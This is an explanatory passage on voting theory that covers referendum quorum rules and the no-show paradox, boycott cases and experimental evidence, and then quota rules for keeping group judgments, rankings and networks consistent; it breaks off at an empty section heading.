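In a referendum, a quorum is a minimum number of voters who must take part, and governments adopt one because they expect many voters to stay at home. The quorums that keep databases consistent are different, because they are groups large enough that any two overlap.

A *participation quorum* sets a minimum number of votes, whether yes or no. Article 75 of Italy's constitution lets a majority of valid votes repeal a law only if a majority of the electorate votes (quoted in International IDEA, *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid*). In Costa Rica, according to International IDEA, turnout must reach 30% for ordinary laws and 40% for constitutional amendments. An *approval quorum* sets a minimum number of yes votes, which must also outnumber the no votes. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019, *What are the best quorum rules?*) put the typical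 participation quorum at half the electorate and the common range for approval quorums at 25% to 40%.

### Counting the yes votes a proposal needs

Suppose n voters can vote yes, vote no or abstain. Let t(a) be the smallest number of yes votes that passes a proposal when the number of abstentions is a. As in a quota pair system, t(a) is at most n − a + 1, a threshold the n − a remaining voters cannot reach. If a formula below gives a higher number, t(a) is n − a + 1.

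- *Majority of votes cast:* t(a) is half the votes cast, rounded down, plus 1.
- *Absolute majority:* t(a) is half the electorate, rounded down, plus 1, whatever the turnout. The quotas that Hermida-Rivera characterised are also fixed numbers of this kind.
- *Approval quorum of k:* t(a) is either k or a majority of the votes cast, whichever is larger.
- *Participation quorum of Q:* t(a) is a majority of the votes cast if at least Q people vote. Otherwise it is n − a + 1.
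- *Rejection quorum of r:* the proposal fails if r people vote no, even if more vote yes. To pass, it needs a majority of the votes cast and at least n − a − r + 1 yes votes, which leaves fewer than r no votes.

The table gives t(a) for 100 voters.

| Rule | 100 votes cast | 70 cast | 50 cast | 49 cast | 30 cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | 51 | 36 | 26 | 25 | 16 |
| Absolute majority | 51 | 51 | cannot pass | cannot pass | cannot pass |
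| Approval quorum of 25 | 51 | 36 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Participation quorum of 50 | 51 | 36 | 26 | cannot pass | cannot pass |
| Rejection quorum of 30 | 71 | 41 | 26 | 25 | 16 |

### When voting backfires

In the no-show paradox, a voter gets a worse result by voting sincerely than by abstaining. The test for avoiding it is the condition that Perry and Powers place on each quota t in a quota pair system: each further abstention must leave t unchanged or lower it by one. If an extra abstention raised t, an opponent could defeat a proposal by abstaining instead of voting no. If it lowered t by more than one, a supporter could save a proposal by abstaining instead of voting yes.

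Majority of votes cast passes the test because t falls by one with every second abstention. An absolute majority also passes, since t stays fixed until too few people vote to reach it, then falls by one with each further abstention. Approval and rejection quorums set t to the larger of two numbers that each pass the test, so they pass too.

Every participation quorum Q of three or more votes fails the test, because t rises from about half of Q to Q when turnout falls below Q. With 100 voters and a quorum of 50, for example, t jumps from 26 to 50 when turnout drops from 50 to 49. If 30 people vote yes and 19 vote no, the proposal fails for lack of turnout, but if one more opponent votes no, it passes by 30 to 20. Against 30 yes votes, the opponents win with at most 19 no votes or at least 30, and lose with any number in between. If there are 20 to 29 opponents, they can win only if enough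 of them stay home to keep the no votes at 19 or fewer.

Freixas and Zwicker (2009), in *Anonymous yes-no voting with abstention and multiple levels of approval*, count rules of this type by listing their minimal winning profiles. The rules can also be counted directly from t, the number of yes votes needed at a given turnout. If everyone abstains, t is 0 or 1, and each time an abstainer decides to vote, t stays the same or rises by one. That makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules for n voters, so for a committee of five, 64 of the 5,040 possible functions pass the test.

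### What the axioms support

In some places, a vote that misses the quorum does not decide the question. Pauly (2013), in *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness*, gives the example of Dutch cities, where the council then decides. Under such a rule, supporters of a proposal can also be hurt by voting. Suppose three of five voters must take part, two have voted no and two abstain. If the fifth votes yes, the result is a valid no. If the fifth abstains, the quorum is not met and the question stays open.

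Houy (2009), in *A characterization of majority voting rules with quorums*, characterised participation quorums that treat yes and no alike. Pauly lists the conditions as anonymity, neutrality, weak Pareto, two monotonicity conditions and a minimal requirement of decisiveness. Participation quorums meet all of these conditions, so the conditions do not prevent a vote from hurting the side it was cast for. Pauly does not find the decisiveness condition appealing enough to recommend the rule, and notes that Houy did not claim otherwise.

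Pauly's own theorem requires that each voter have a ballot that is best for them whatever the others do, whether they prefer a yes to an invalid result and an invalid result to a no, or have the opposite ranking. It also imposes a quorum condition: if a vote is invalid although one side is ahead, it must remain invalid when neither side has more votes than before. Pauly proves that an anonymous, neutral and weakly Paretian rule meets these requirements if and only if, for some fixed number q, an option wins exactly when it has more votes than the other and at least q votes. The quorum therefore applies to the winning side's votes, not to turnout.

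The theorem relies heavily on the quorum condition, which excludes lead-of-k rules even though they also give no reason to abstain. With a required lead of two, for instance, a 2–0 vote is decisive but a 3–2 vote is not. The theorem also does not cover voters who care most about getting a valid result. If the no side is one vote short of the quorum, such a voter may do best to vote no despite preferring yes.

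For referendums in which the status quo is the default, Pauly derives the approval quorum from a similar list, which here requires that each voter have a best ballot and that it be the sincere one. Suppose a proposal needs the support of more than half of 100 voters and a turnout of at least 60. With 55 yes votes and 4 no votes it fails, but with a fifth no vote it passes. Opponents always have a best ballot under this rule, but it is to abstain rather than to vote no.

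Côrte-Real and Pereira (2004) show in *The voter who wasn't there* that when people may abstain, no voting rule can guarantee a representative outcome without assuming something about the abstainers' preferences. In the 30–19 vote, if the 51 abstainers all oppose the proposal, the electorate is against it by 70 to 30, and if they all support it, the electorate is in favour by 81 to 19. Either passing or rejecting the proposal could therefore go against the majority. Côrte-Real and Pereira recommend deciding first how to interpret abstention and then deriving the rule from that choice. For example, counting abstainers as opponents leads to an absolute majority, and counting them as indifferent leads to a majority of votes cast. A participation quorum fits neither reading, because its effect on a proposal depends on how many other people abstain.

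### Boycotts

Opponents have used this weakness for a century. In the Weimar Republic, referendums on confiscating royal property in 1926 and repudiating German war guilt in 1929 each got more than 93% of the votes, but both were void because too few people took part. Every Italian referendum to repeal a law between 1997 and 2009 fell short of the quorum. In 1999 turnout was 49.6% and about nine in ten voters said yes, so roughly 200,000 more no votes would have carried the proposal. In 2005 Catholic bishops urged people to abstain from a vote on fertility treatment and embryo research, and only about a quarter of the electorate took part.

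Legislators can do the same by walking out. In August 2025 Democrats in the Texas House of Representatives left the state to delay a vote on new congressional districts, because the House needs 100 of its 150 members present.

From 1997, Oregon required a turnout of 50% for local property tax measures. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) cites a study of 1,117 measures, of which 141 failed because of the quorum. Half of those 141 would have passed even if enough extra voters had turned out to meet the quorum and all of them had voted no.

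Herrera and Mattozzi also explain why campaigns give up. In their model, two parties spend money to bring their own supporters to the polls. Neither party knows what share of the electorate supports the reform, and every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. In their worked example, victory is worth 4 to each party, and a party that spends x gets a fraction 1 − e⁻ˣ of its supporters to vote. Without a quorum, each party spends 0.69, half of each party's supporters vote, and the reform passes half the time.

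A participation quorum q can let the status quo party win without spending anything. If only half the reform's supporters vote, those voters reach the quorum alone only when supporters make up more than 2q of the electorate, so the status quo party wins with probability 2q. Campaigning gives it a probability of 0.5 but costs 0.69. Because winning is worth 4, that cost is equivalent to losing 17 percentage points of that probability, which leaves 0.33. The party therefore stops campaigning once 2q exceeds 0.33, which means a quorum of just over 16%.

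| Participation quorum | Status quo party spends | Reform party spends | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Herrera and Mattozzi calculate that expected turnout is 35% with a 40% quorum but 50% with no quorum, which they call the quorum paradox. They find that the quorum should be only 12% if the aim is a turnout of 40%, because the status quo party then boycotts only when turnout would have been below 40% anyway.

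The reform is more likely to pass with a 25% quorum than with no quorum. The reform party brings out 62% of its supporters, who meet the quorum alone if they make up just over 40% of the electorate. No opponents turn out, because their party relies entirely on low turnout to block the reform, so the reform can pass with only minority support.

Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, find the same two kinds of mistake in a model where individuals choose whether to vote. The number of potential voters is random, voting costs nothing, and people know what share of the population is on each side. Suppose the participation quorum is 40%, with 42% in favour of a reform and 45% against. If everyone votes, the status quo wins. But if all the other opponents stay at home, a single opponent's vote cannot outweigh the supporters and could supply the last vote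 needed for the quorum. Each opponent therefore has a reason to stay at home, and the reform passes. They find such a boycott most plausible when support is only slightly above the quorum.

Under an approval quorum, a vote against a proposal can never help it pass, so in this model everyone votes sincerely. Suppose a planner cares about participation and wants a reform to pass whenever its supporters outnumber its opponents and the two groups together make up at least a share q of the population. Maniquet and Morelli prove that an approval quorum of q produces the planner's choice in more cases than a participation quorum of q.

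The theorem compares participation and approval quorums set at the same number, which limits its use. At 50%, the typical participation quorum, no cases separate them, so they do equally well. A more useful comparison is with an approval quorum half as high. Any proposal that meets a participation quorum of Q and wins a majority has more than Q/2 yes votes, so an approval quorum of Q/2 never blocks a proposal that the participation quorum would pass. The approval quorum also passes lopsided votes at lower turnout, such as 30–19.

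Researchers disagree about whether approval quorums discourage voting. An earlier version of Herrera and Mattozzi's paper concludes that turnout and approval quorums always lead to the same equilibria. Once opponents stop campaigning and stay at home, every vote is a yes vote, so a minimum turnout is the same requirement as a minimum number of yes votes. Maniquet and Morelli instead assume that voting takes no effort, so voters never gain by abstaining under an approval quorum, whereas Herrera and Mattozzi's parties save money by not campaigning when they expect the proposal to miss the quorum. An approval quorum prevents no votes from helping a proposal meet the quorum, but it does not give opponents a reason to vote.

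### Experiments and turnout data

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues tested the participation, approval and rejection quorums in a laboratory. Each electorate had nine members, who were randomly assigned to support either change or the status quo. Members knew their own side and the odds of being assigned to each side, but not the other members' sides. Everyone on the winning side earned 425 points. Voting cost a random amount between 0 and 100 points and earned the voter 25 points whatever the result, so about a quarter of members gained from voting even if it changed nothing. These members represented people who vote out of duty. The participation quorum was four votes, the approval quorum three yes votes and the rejection quorum four no votes.

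The table gives the theoretical predictions, as the percentage of each side that votes.

| Rule | Each member supports change with probability 5/9: opponents, supporters | With probability 6/9: opponents, supporters |
|---|---|---|
| No quorum | 87, 83 | 85, 72 |
| Participation quorum | 87, 83 or 35, 85 or 0, 99 | 0, 87 |
| Approval quorum | 85, 84 | 68, 74 |
| Rejection quorum | 99, 62 | 100, 64 |

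In the experiment, the participation quorum led opponents of change to abstain, while the approval quorum had almost no effect on their turnout. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues recommend an approval quorum to prevent a proposal from passing with few votes, and a rejection quorum to protect a minority that opposes change.

The result for approval quorums depends on dutiful voters, who enjoy voting. The 2016 experiment by Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues had none, and both quorums reduced turnout and made complete boycotts much more likely, though the approval quorum had smaller effects. The theory for that experiment had five equilibria under either quorum. With dutiful voters, there is one under the approval quorum and up to three under the participation quorum. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues defend their assumption that a quarter of voters are dutiful by pointing to American local elections,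 where turnout is often below 30% and sometimes below 20%. That makes a quarter a reasonable guess for the United States, but boycotts could also occur under an approval quorum in a country where people have a weaker sense of duty to vote.

Evidence from real referendums is consistent with the laboratory results. *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (Conraria and Magalhães, 2014) studied referendums in European Union countries from 1970 to 2007 and found that a participation quorum was associated with an increase in abstention of more than ten percentage points, while an approval quorum had no such effect. Countries with and without quorums differ in other ways, so these data alone cannot prove that the quorum caused the increase. The laboratory results make that explanation more likely because only the rule changed in those experiments.

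Low turnout is not always the result of a boycott. *Why is participation low in referendums?* reports that far fewer people vote in referendums than in elections for office, both in Latin America and worldwide. In 2021, about 7% of Mexico's electorate voted on whether to investigate past political leaders, compared with 63% in the 2018 national elections.

### Three votes in 2025

In June 2025 Italians voted on four proposals about employment law and one about citizenship. Nearly nine in ten voters supported the employment proposals and about two thirds supported the citizenship one, but all five failed because turnout was about 30%, below the quorum. Several leaders of the governing parties had encouraged people to abstain. The results don't show how many of the 70% who didn't vote followed that advice and how many had no interest. About a quarter of the whole electorate voted for the employment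 proposals, so the result would have been close even under a low approval quorum.

Taiwan has used both turnout and approval quorums. Until the end of 2017 it required half the electorate to vote, and all six national proposals put to voters in 2004 and 2008 fell short. It then switched to an approval quorum, which requires yes votes from a quarter of the electorate. Seven of ten proposals passed in 2018, though local elections on the same day helped turnout. In August 2025 about 4.3 million people voted to restart a nuclear power plant and 1.5 million voted against. The proposal failed because it needed 5 million yes votes. Opponents could vote no without helping the proposal reach the quorum, but turnout was still below 30%.

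Slovenia applies its quorum to voters who oppose a law passed by parliament. To block the law, they must outnumber its supporters and make up at least a fifth of the electorate. In November 2025 about 53% of voters rejected a law on assisted dying, with turnout of about 41%. The opponents were therefore roughly 22% of the electorate, just over the requirement. A boycott by the law's supporters would not have saved it, since the opponents reached a fifth on their own, but higher turnout among supporters could have.

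### The case for a quorum

The main argument for a quorum is that the people who turn out may not represent those who don't. A small group that gains a lot from a proposal has a strong reason to vote, while a large group whose members each lose a little may not notice. Maniquet and Morelli add that reformers choose the question and have time to study it, whereas some people who seem indifferent would support the status quo if they knew more or could vote more easily.

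*Measuring social consensus* (Flater 2024) treats a vote as a measurement. If enough people vote but support is too low, there is evidence that no consensus exists. If too few vote, there is only "an absence of evidence". This reasoning justifies declining to act on a 3% turnout, but not the participation quorum's treatment of a 30–19 vote, because an extra no vote is evidence against the proposal.

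Approval quorums and absolute majorities give the same protection without that defect. Vermeule (2007) argues in *Absolute Majority Rules* that requiring a majority of all eligible members protects majorities from strategic behaviour by minorities, such as calling a vote when many members are away. However, these rules count every absent supporter as an opponent. In 1979, 51.6% of Scottish voters supported a devolved assembly, but they made up only 32.9% of the electorate, short of the 40% approval quorum Parliament had set. The status quo prevailed, although even fewer people had voted for it. A quorum that applies only to change therefore stops an unrepresentative minority from changing the status quo but can let another such minority preserve it.

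Kirneva and Nuñez (2023), in *Legitimacy of collective decisions*, propose a voting procedure that needs no quorum. They point out that a minority can defeat a participation quorum by staying away, even when people vote one after another and can see earlier votes. In their procedure, 2p + 1 people vote, and then p + 1 of them, chosen at random, say in turn whether they approve the winner. The winner is adopted as soon as one of them approves. A winner that a true majority supports is certain to be approved, because any p + 1 people include at least one member of that majority. If all of them disapprove, a lottery decides, with odds proportional to the votes. The possibility of a lottery gives people a reason to vote for the option they prefer. Kirneva and Nuñez prove that the majority's choice wins in every equilibrium, even if people may abstain. The procedure suits a committee better than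 a country, since it could require questioning half the electorate one person at a time.

### Inferring what non-voters want

If a quorum exists to guard against unrepresentative voters, it should be possible to set its level statistically. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) does this. Votes arrive over a fixed period, and each day a planner either adopts the leading option or waits. The planner is rewarded for a correct decision, meaning one that matches the majority of the whole electorate, and penalized for each day of waiting. The model assumes that every possible number of supporters is equally likely before any votes arrive, and that the order in which people vote is unrelated to their opinions.

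Under these assumptions, the people who have voted are a random sample of the electorate. If 30 of 101 voters have said yes and 19 have said no, the chance that most of the 101 are in favour is more than 98%. With three yes votes and one no vote from an electorate of seven, the chance is 13 in 14.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that the best policy is to stop when the lead reaches a threshold that depends on the date and on the number of votes so far. No simple formula gives the exact threshold, but they find a close approximation. With a lead of d among s votes from an electorate of N, the strength of the evidence is

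d²/s × N/(N − s).

The first factor compares the lead with chance, since s coin tosses typically give a lead of about √s. The second factor grows as fewer people remain who could reverse the result. Voting stops when the product of the two factors reaches a threshold that falls to zero by the deadline. The leading option then wins, whatever the turnout.

On any given date, the required lead increases with turnout until half the electorate has voted. Up to that point, a no vote lowers the lead and raises the requirement, so it can never change the result to yes. The requirement falls quickly enough for a no vote to do so only near full turnout.

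The evidence comes from Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on software changes and spending. Two of the three researchers work for Parity Technologies, which develops Polkadot's software. Under Polkadot's current rule, a proposal passes as soon as both its share of the votes and its turnout exceed thresholds that fall over 28 days, and fails if it has not passed by the deadline. Bhatt and colleagues kept 952 referendums with usable records from the 1,824 between June 2023 and October 2025. They set the rule's parameters on the earlier half and then replayed the votes in the later half.

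| Error tolerance | Decisions that differed from the final majority | Median time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 22 days |
| 5% | 5.2% | 20 days |
| 2% | 1.7% | 15 days |
| 1% | 1.3% | 11.5 days |

At a tolerance of 2%, the rule reached a decision by day 10.8 in half the referendums, and eight of the 466 decisions differed from the final majority. At the expected turnout, it required leads of about 63 votes to 7 on day 5, 82 to 29 on day 10 and 89 to 59 on day 20. If people voted in random order, a lead like the one on day 10 would leave a risk of error below one in ten million. Bhatt and colleagues had to require such large leads to keep actual errors within 2%, because Polkadot's early voters are not a random sample.

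The test also covers less than the theory does. It counts an early decision as an error if it differed from the majority of the accounts that eventually voted, about 159 on average. The test therefore shows that early voters can predict later ones, but provides no evidence about the people who never voted. Bhatt and colleagues set the size of the electorate at 496, the highest turnout in the earlier half of the data. They counted each account once, while Polkadot weights votes by the number of tokens and how long their holders agree to lock them up. The two methods gave different winners in about 17% of referendums.

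Voters might also adapt to the new rule. A minority that cannot win early could hold back its votes until the required lead is small, then cast them together near the deadline. Bhatt and colleagues suggest opening the vote to randomly chosen groups in turn, so that people's opinions cannot affect when they vote. Opinions could still affect whether people vote at all, as in a boycott.

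## Linked questions: thresholds that keep collective answers consistent

The rules so far settle questions one at a time. When the answer to one question follows from the answers to others, thresholds that suit each question separately can produce contradictory group answers.

### A court that contradicts itself

Three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract must decide whether the defendant had a duty not to do something, whether the defendant did it, and whether the defendant is liable. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the first two answers are both yes.

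| | Was there a duty? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority finds that the defendant had a duty, broke it and is not liable. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) traces the example to a 1986 article by Kornhauser and Sager, and a similar one to Vacca in 1921. Kornhauser and Sager pointed out that the verdict depends on the procedure. The defendant wins if the court votes only on liability, but loses if it votes on the duty and the act and derives the verdict from those votes. The philosopher Philip Pettit later named the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. It also arises outside the law. For example, majorities can hold that a budget deficit is affordable, that health spending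 should rise if a deficit is affordable, and that health spending should not rise.

If each judge answered the questions about the duty and the act by tossing a coin for each, and then drew the right conclusion, the contradiction would arise in 6 of 64 cases. In a large electorate the chance would approach one in four, because about half the voters would say yes to each question but only about a quarter would say yes to both.

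Majority voting gives consistent answers if the voters can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all to the left or all to the right of those who say no. With an odd number of voters, the majority then always agrees with the voter in the middle, whose answers are consistent. The three judges cannot line up this way because each disagrees with the other two on one question, so whoever stood in the middle would separate two judges who agree.

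### Why independent rules have quotas

A rule is *independent* if the result on each question depends only on the votes on that question. A court's rule is not independent if it derives liability from the votes on the duty and the act. In the example, the court holds the defendant liable although two of the three judges voted against liability.

Dietrich and List prove that quota rules are the only rules that are independent, anonymous and monotonic. They assume that voters may report any complete and consistent set of answers, and that the group accepts each answer in some cases but not in others. Independence and monotonicity give each answer its own winning family, and every anonymous winning family has a quota. The second assumption ensures that the quota lies between 1 and n.

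The proof does not require any relation between the quotas of different answers, so yes and no to the same question can have different quotas. If both quotas are low, the group may accept both answers.

### How high the quotas must be

A set of answers is a *minimal contradictory set* if its members cannot all be right, but dropping any one of them leaves a compatible set. In the court, one such set is "duty", "did it" and "not liable". Two others are "no duty" with "liable", and "did not do it" with "liable". A yes and a no to the same question also form one.

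For a group of n voters, Dietrich and List's condition requires that, in every minimal contradictory set of answers, the values of (n − quota) sum to less than n. The proof counts the voters who reject each answer.

1. Suppose the group accepts every answer in the set. At most n − quota voters reject each answer. Every voter is consistent and so rejects at least one answer, which makes at least n rejections in all. If the sum is smaller than n, this is impossible.
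2. If the sum is at least n, give each voter one answer to reject, without giving any answer to more than n − quota voters. The voter accepts all the others, which are compatible because the set is minimal. Every answer then reaches its quota, and the group contradicts itself.

Under simple majority in the court, each of the three answers can pass with one judge rejecting it, so the sum is 3, which is not smaller than 3.

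If all quotas are equal and the largest minimal contradictory set has k answers, the quota must exceed n(k − 1)/k to guarantee consistency. Any k winning coalitions then share a voter, so the group can accept all k answers only if some voter does too. Simple majority therefore guarantees consistency when no minimal contradictory set has more than two answers. When the largest has three, simple majority fails for every group of three or more, except a group of four. There a majority is three votes, so each accepted answer has at most one opponent, and at least one voter must accept all three.

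The quotas need not be equal. Nine judges could require seven votes for "duty", seven for "did it" and five for "not liable", since these quotas allow at most 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 dissenting votes, fewer than the number of judges.

### Why equal quotas cannot answer everything

A rule is *complete* if the group always answers yes or no to every question. Let the quotas for yes and no be q and q′. If q − 1 voters say yes, yes falls one vote short, so the other n − q + 1 voters must be enough for no, which means q + q′ is at most n + 1. To keep the group from accepting both answers, the sum must also be greater than n, which is the consistency condition applied to yes and no. A rule that always gives exactly one answer therefore has q + q′ = n + 1.

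If yes and no have the same quota on every question, completeness requires that quota to be at most (n + 1)/2, where n is the number of voters. If three answers form a minimal contradictory set, consistency requires the quota to be more than 2n/3. No quota meets both requirements when there are two or more voters.

Giving up anonymity allows only dictatorships when every answer has the same winning family and some set of three answers is contradictory. Completeness and consistency make that family yes-no neutral, and the contradictory set requires any three winning coalitions to share a voter. Only a dictatorship has both properties, by the proof in the section on quorum systems. List credits this result to Nehring and Puppe.

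Unequal quotas sometimes solve the problem, but they have serious drawbacks. Let a, b and c be the court's quotas for "duty", "did it" and "liable". The quotas for the opposite answers are then n + 1 − a, n + 1 − b and n + 1 − c.

1. "No duty" contradicts "liable", so (n + 1 − a) + c must exceed n. This means that c is at least a. In the same way, c is at least b.
2. "Duty", "did it" and "not liable" contradict one another, so a + b + (n + 1 − c) must exceed 2n. This means that a + b is at least n + c.
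3. Since c is at least a, the second step makes b at least n. Since c is at least b, it also makes a at least n. All three quotas are therefore n.

The only quota rule that always gives the court complete and consistent answers requires unanimity for every yes. Under this rule, the court in the example finds no duty, no act and no liability, although two of the three judges said yes to each of the first two questions.

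The table gives the solutions for other links between questions when there are two or more voters. The quotas are for yes, and the quota for no is n + 1 minus the quota for yes.

| How question C depends on A and B | Quotas that give complete and consistent answers |
|---|---|
| No link | any |
| C is "A and B" | n for all three |
| C is "A or B" | 1 for all three |
| C is "if A, then B" | n for A, 1 for B and for C |
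| C is "A if and only if B" | none |

Dietrich and List illustrate the "if A, then B" case with a government that must decide whether another country has weapons of mass destruction and whether to act against it. The only available rule requires every member to agree that the weapons exist, but only one member to support action. They call it "questionable".

When C is "A if and only if B", the sets {A, not B, C} and {not A, B, C} are both contradictory, so the quotas in each must add up to more than 2n. Adding the two sums gives 2(n + 1) + 2c > 4n, where c is the quota for C, so c must be n. The sets {A, B, not C} and {not A, not B, not C} likewise make the quota for "not C" equal to n. But the quotas for C and "not C" must add up to n + 1, which is less than 2n for any group of two or more, so no quotas meet all these requirements.

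### Cycles among several options

The same inequality determines when a supermajority rule prevents cycles. Suppose voters rank m options without ties, and x beats y when at least q of the n voters prefer x. "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a" form a minimal contradictory set, and the longest such set is a cycle through all m options. The condition becomes m(n − q) < n, so a quota prevents cycles exactly when q is greater than n(m − 1)/m. Craven (1971) showed that quotas above this level are enough, as did Ferejohn and Grether (1974) in *On a class of rational social decision procedures*. Dietrich and List derive the result as a special case of their own.

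The table gives the smallest quota that rules out cycles.

| Voters | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 100 | 51 | 67 | 76 | 81 | 91 |

With a quota of 4, a committee of five cannot produce a cycle of preferences among four options, but it can among five. Suppose member A ranks the options a, b, c, d, e, member B ranks them b, c, d, e, a, and so on, with each member starting one place later. Then a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, d beats e and e beats a, each by four votes to one, so every option loses to another.

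Preventing cycles guarantees that at least one option is unbeaten, but there may be several. Suppose two members rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and one ranks c, a, b. Under simple majority the options form a cycle. With a quota of 4, the only win is b over c, so a and b are both unbeaten and the committee still has to choose between them.

The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved a version for all winning families in 1979. The *Nakamura number* of a family is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. Cycles are impossible exactly when there are fewer options than this number. In a cycle of m options, a winning coalition supports each of the m steps. A voter who belonged to all m coalitions would have cyclical preferences, so the coalitions have no common member. Conversely, if m winning coalitions have no common member, each can be assigned one step of a cycle.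 Every voter is missing from at least one coalition and can rank the options to support every step except that coalition's.

For a quota q below n, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up. Simple majority has Nakamura number 3, or 4 when there are four voters. A requirement of 60 votes out of 100 also has Nakamura number 3, so it is no better than 51 at preventing cycles. Yes-no neutral families without a dictator have Nakamura number 3, because any three winning coalitions in a yes-no neutral family are guaranteed to overlap only if there is a dictator.

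Also in 1979, Greenberg extended the bound to a continuous range of options, such as all the ways of dividing a limited budget. Suppose the options vary in d dimensions, voters' preferences change smoothly, and every voter finds a compromise between two options at least as good as the worse of them. Then a quota above nd/(d + 1) guarantees an unbeaten option. A simple majority is enough for a single spending level. Two independent spending levels need more than two thirds of the voters, the same as three separate options.

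### When someone must have a veto

When there are as many options as voters, only a unanimity quota prevents cycles, so every voter has a veto. If the rule doesn't have to be anonymous, preventing cycles still requires at least one voter to have a veto. Without any vetoes, for each of the n voters there would be a winning coalition that excludes that voter. These n coalitions would have no common member, so n options could form a cycle.

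Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, prove a similar result for debates. Each participant reports which arguments attack which others, and the group combines the reports. Suppose no participant reports a cycle of attacks. If there are at least as many arguments as participants, any neutral and independent rule that never produces a cycle gives some participant a veto over every attack. The result depends on neutrality, which here means treating all attacks alike. Without it, a group could number the arguments and accept, by simple majority, only attacks from a lower number to a higher one. This would prevent cycles without giving anyone a veto, but the numbering would limit which attacks could be accepted.

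Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, drop the neutrality requirement. They consider rules that never produce cycles, compare each pair of options using only the votes on that pair, and follow strict unanimous preferences. If there are more options than voters, some voter can veto the decision on at least a critical number of pairs, which depends on the numbers of options and voters. Using a different family of winning coalitions for each pair can therefore limit the veto to some pairs but cannot remove it.

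### Judges who abstain

Contradictions arise more easily when voters answer only some of the questions. Terzopoulou's *Quota Rules for Incomplete Judgments* (2020) describes a college board deciding whether to contract with farm A, whether to contract with farm B, and whether to offer fresh fruit, which only these farms can supply. Of 100 members, 80 vote against farm B and abstain on the other two questions. The other 20 vote against farm A, for farm B and for fruit. By a majority of votes cast, the board rejects farm A 20–0, rejects farm B 80–20 and approves offering fruit 20–0.

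When only pairs of answers can contradict each other, a majority of votes cast keeps the collective answers consistent if no one abstains. Abstentions can make them inconsistent. Suppose proposals X and Y are incompatible. Voters 1 and 3 support X and abstain on Y, while voter 2 opposes X and supports Y. Then X passes 2–1 and Y passes 1–0.

Deciding each question by a majority of votes cast can give inconsistent answers whenever answers to different questions can contradict one another. One voter can accept part of a minimal contradictory set of answers and a second voter the rest, while everyone else abstains, so every answer in the set passes unopposed. Terzopoulou concludes that inconsistency is possible on every set of questions, but a single question is an exception, since yes and no can't both have more votes.

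With abstentions, fixed quotas avoid the problem under the same inequality as before, because the proof counts only the voters who do not support an answer, including abstainers. A required lead, however, must exceed two thirds of the number of voters, up from one third without abstentions. For example, nine voters facing a contradictory set of three answers need a lead of more than three votes if nobody abstains, so at least 7–2. If abstentions are allowed, a lead of six is not enough. When the voters split into three groups of three, and each group accepts a different pair of answers and abstains on the third, all three answers pass 6–0.

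If everyone abstains, fixed quotas produce no answer unless one of them is 0. Quotas that vary with the number of abstentions can always produce one. For two incompatible proposals, X and Y, the group can accept each proposal if more than half of all voters, including those who abstain, say yes, and reject it otherwise. The quota for no then falls as abstentions rise, the group always reaches a decision, and X and Y never both pass.

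The court's unanimity rule can give inconsistent answers when judges abstain. If all three judges vote "liable" but abstain on whether there was a duty, the court finds the defendant liable but also finds that there was no duty, because that question did not get three yes votes. To avoid this, the court would have to count a vote for liability as a yes to the other two questions.

### Networks and clusters

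Rankings and attacks between arguments are both networks of links between pairs of things. In *Graph Aggregation*, Endriss and Grandi (2016) study the general case, in which each voter submits a network on the same set of points and the group decides which links to include. Whether a quota works depends on which property the group's network must share with the voters' networks.

Some properties are easy to keep. If every voter's links run both ways, the two directions of a link always have the same supporters, so any rule with equal quotas keeps links two-way. If every voter ranks each pair of options one way or the other, simple majority also ranks every pair when the number of voters is odd. And if the participants in a debate agree that no argument in some set attacks another, any positive quota preserves their agreement, because an attack within the set has no supporters.

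Transitivity is much harder to keep. Suppose three computer programs sort the points x, y and z into clusters. The first groups only x and y, the second only y and z, and the third all three. By majority, x belongs with y and y with z, but x does not belong with z, which is not a possible clustering. The pattern of votes is the same as in the court. If all links have the same quota q, ruling out the contradictory set "x with y", "y with z" and "x not with z" requires q + q + (n + 1 − q) to exceed 2n, so q must be n.

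Endriss and Grandi prove that, even without anonymity and neutrality, the only rules that preserve transitivity are *oligarchies*, under which a fixed group of voters must all agree to a link. They assume at least three points and a rule that decides each link separately, includes every link that all voters include, and excludes every link that no voter includes.

1. Suppose coalition S wins on the link from x to y. Let everyone include the link from y to z, and let exactly the members of S include the links from x to y and from x to z. The group includes the first two links, so by transitivity it must include the third. S therefore also wins on the link from x to z. Repeating the argument shows that all links between different points have the same winning coalitions.
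2. Suppose S and T both win. Let S include the link from x to y and T the link from y to z, so that exactly the voters in both coalitions need to include the link from x to z. The group must include that link, so the voters common to S and T also win.
3. It follows that the voters common to all winning coalitions form a winning coalition themselves. They are the oligarchs.

If the network must also link every pair of points in at least one direction, as a ranking does, the oligarchy has only one member. Arrow's impossibility theorem is a special case of this result.

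### Leaving questions open or answering them in order

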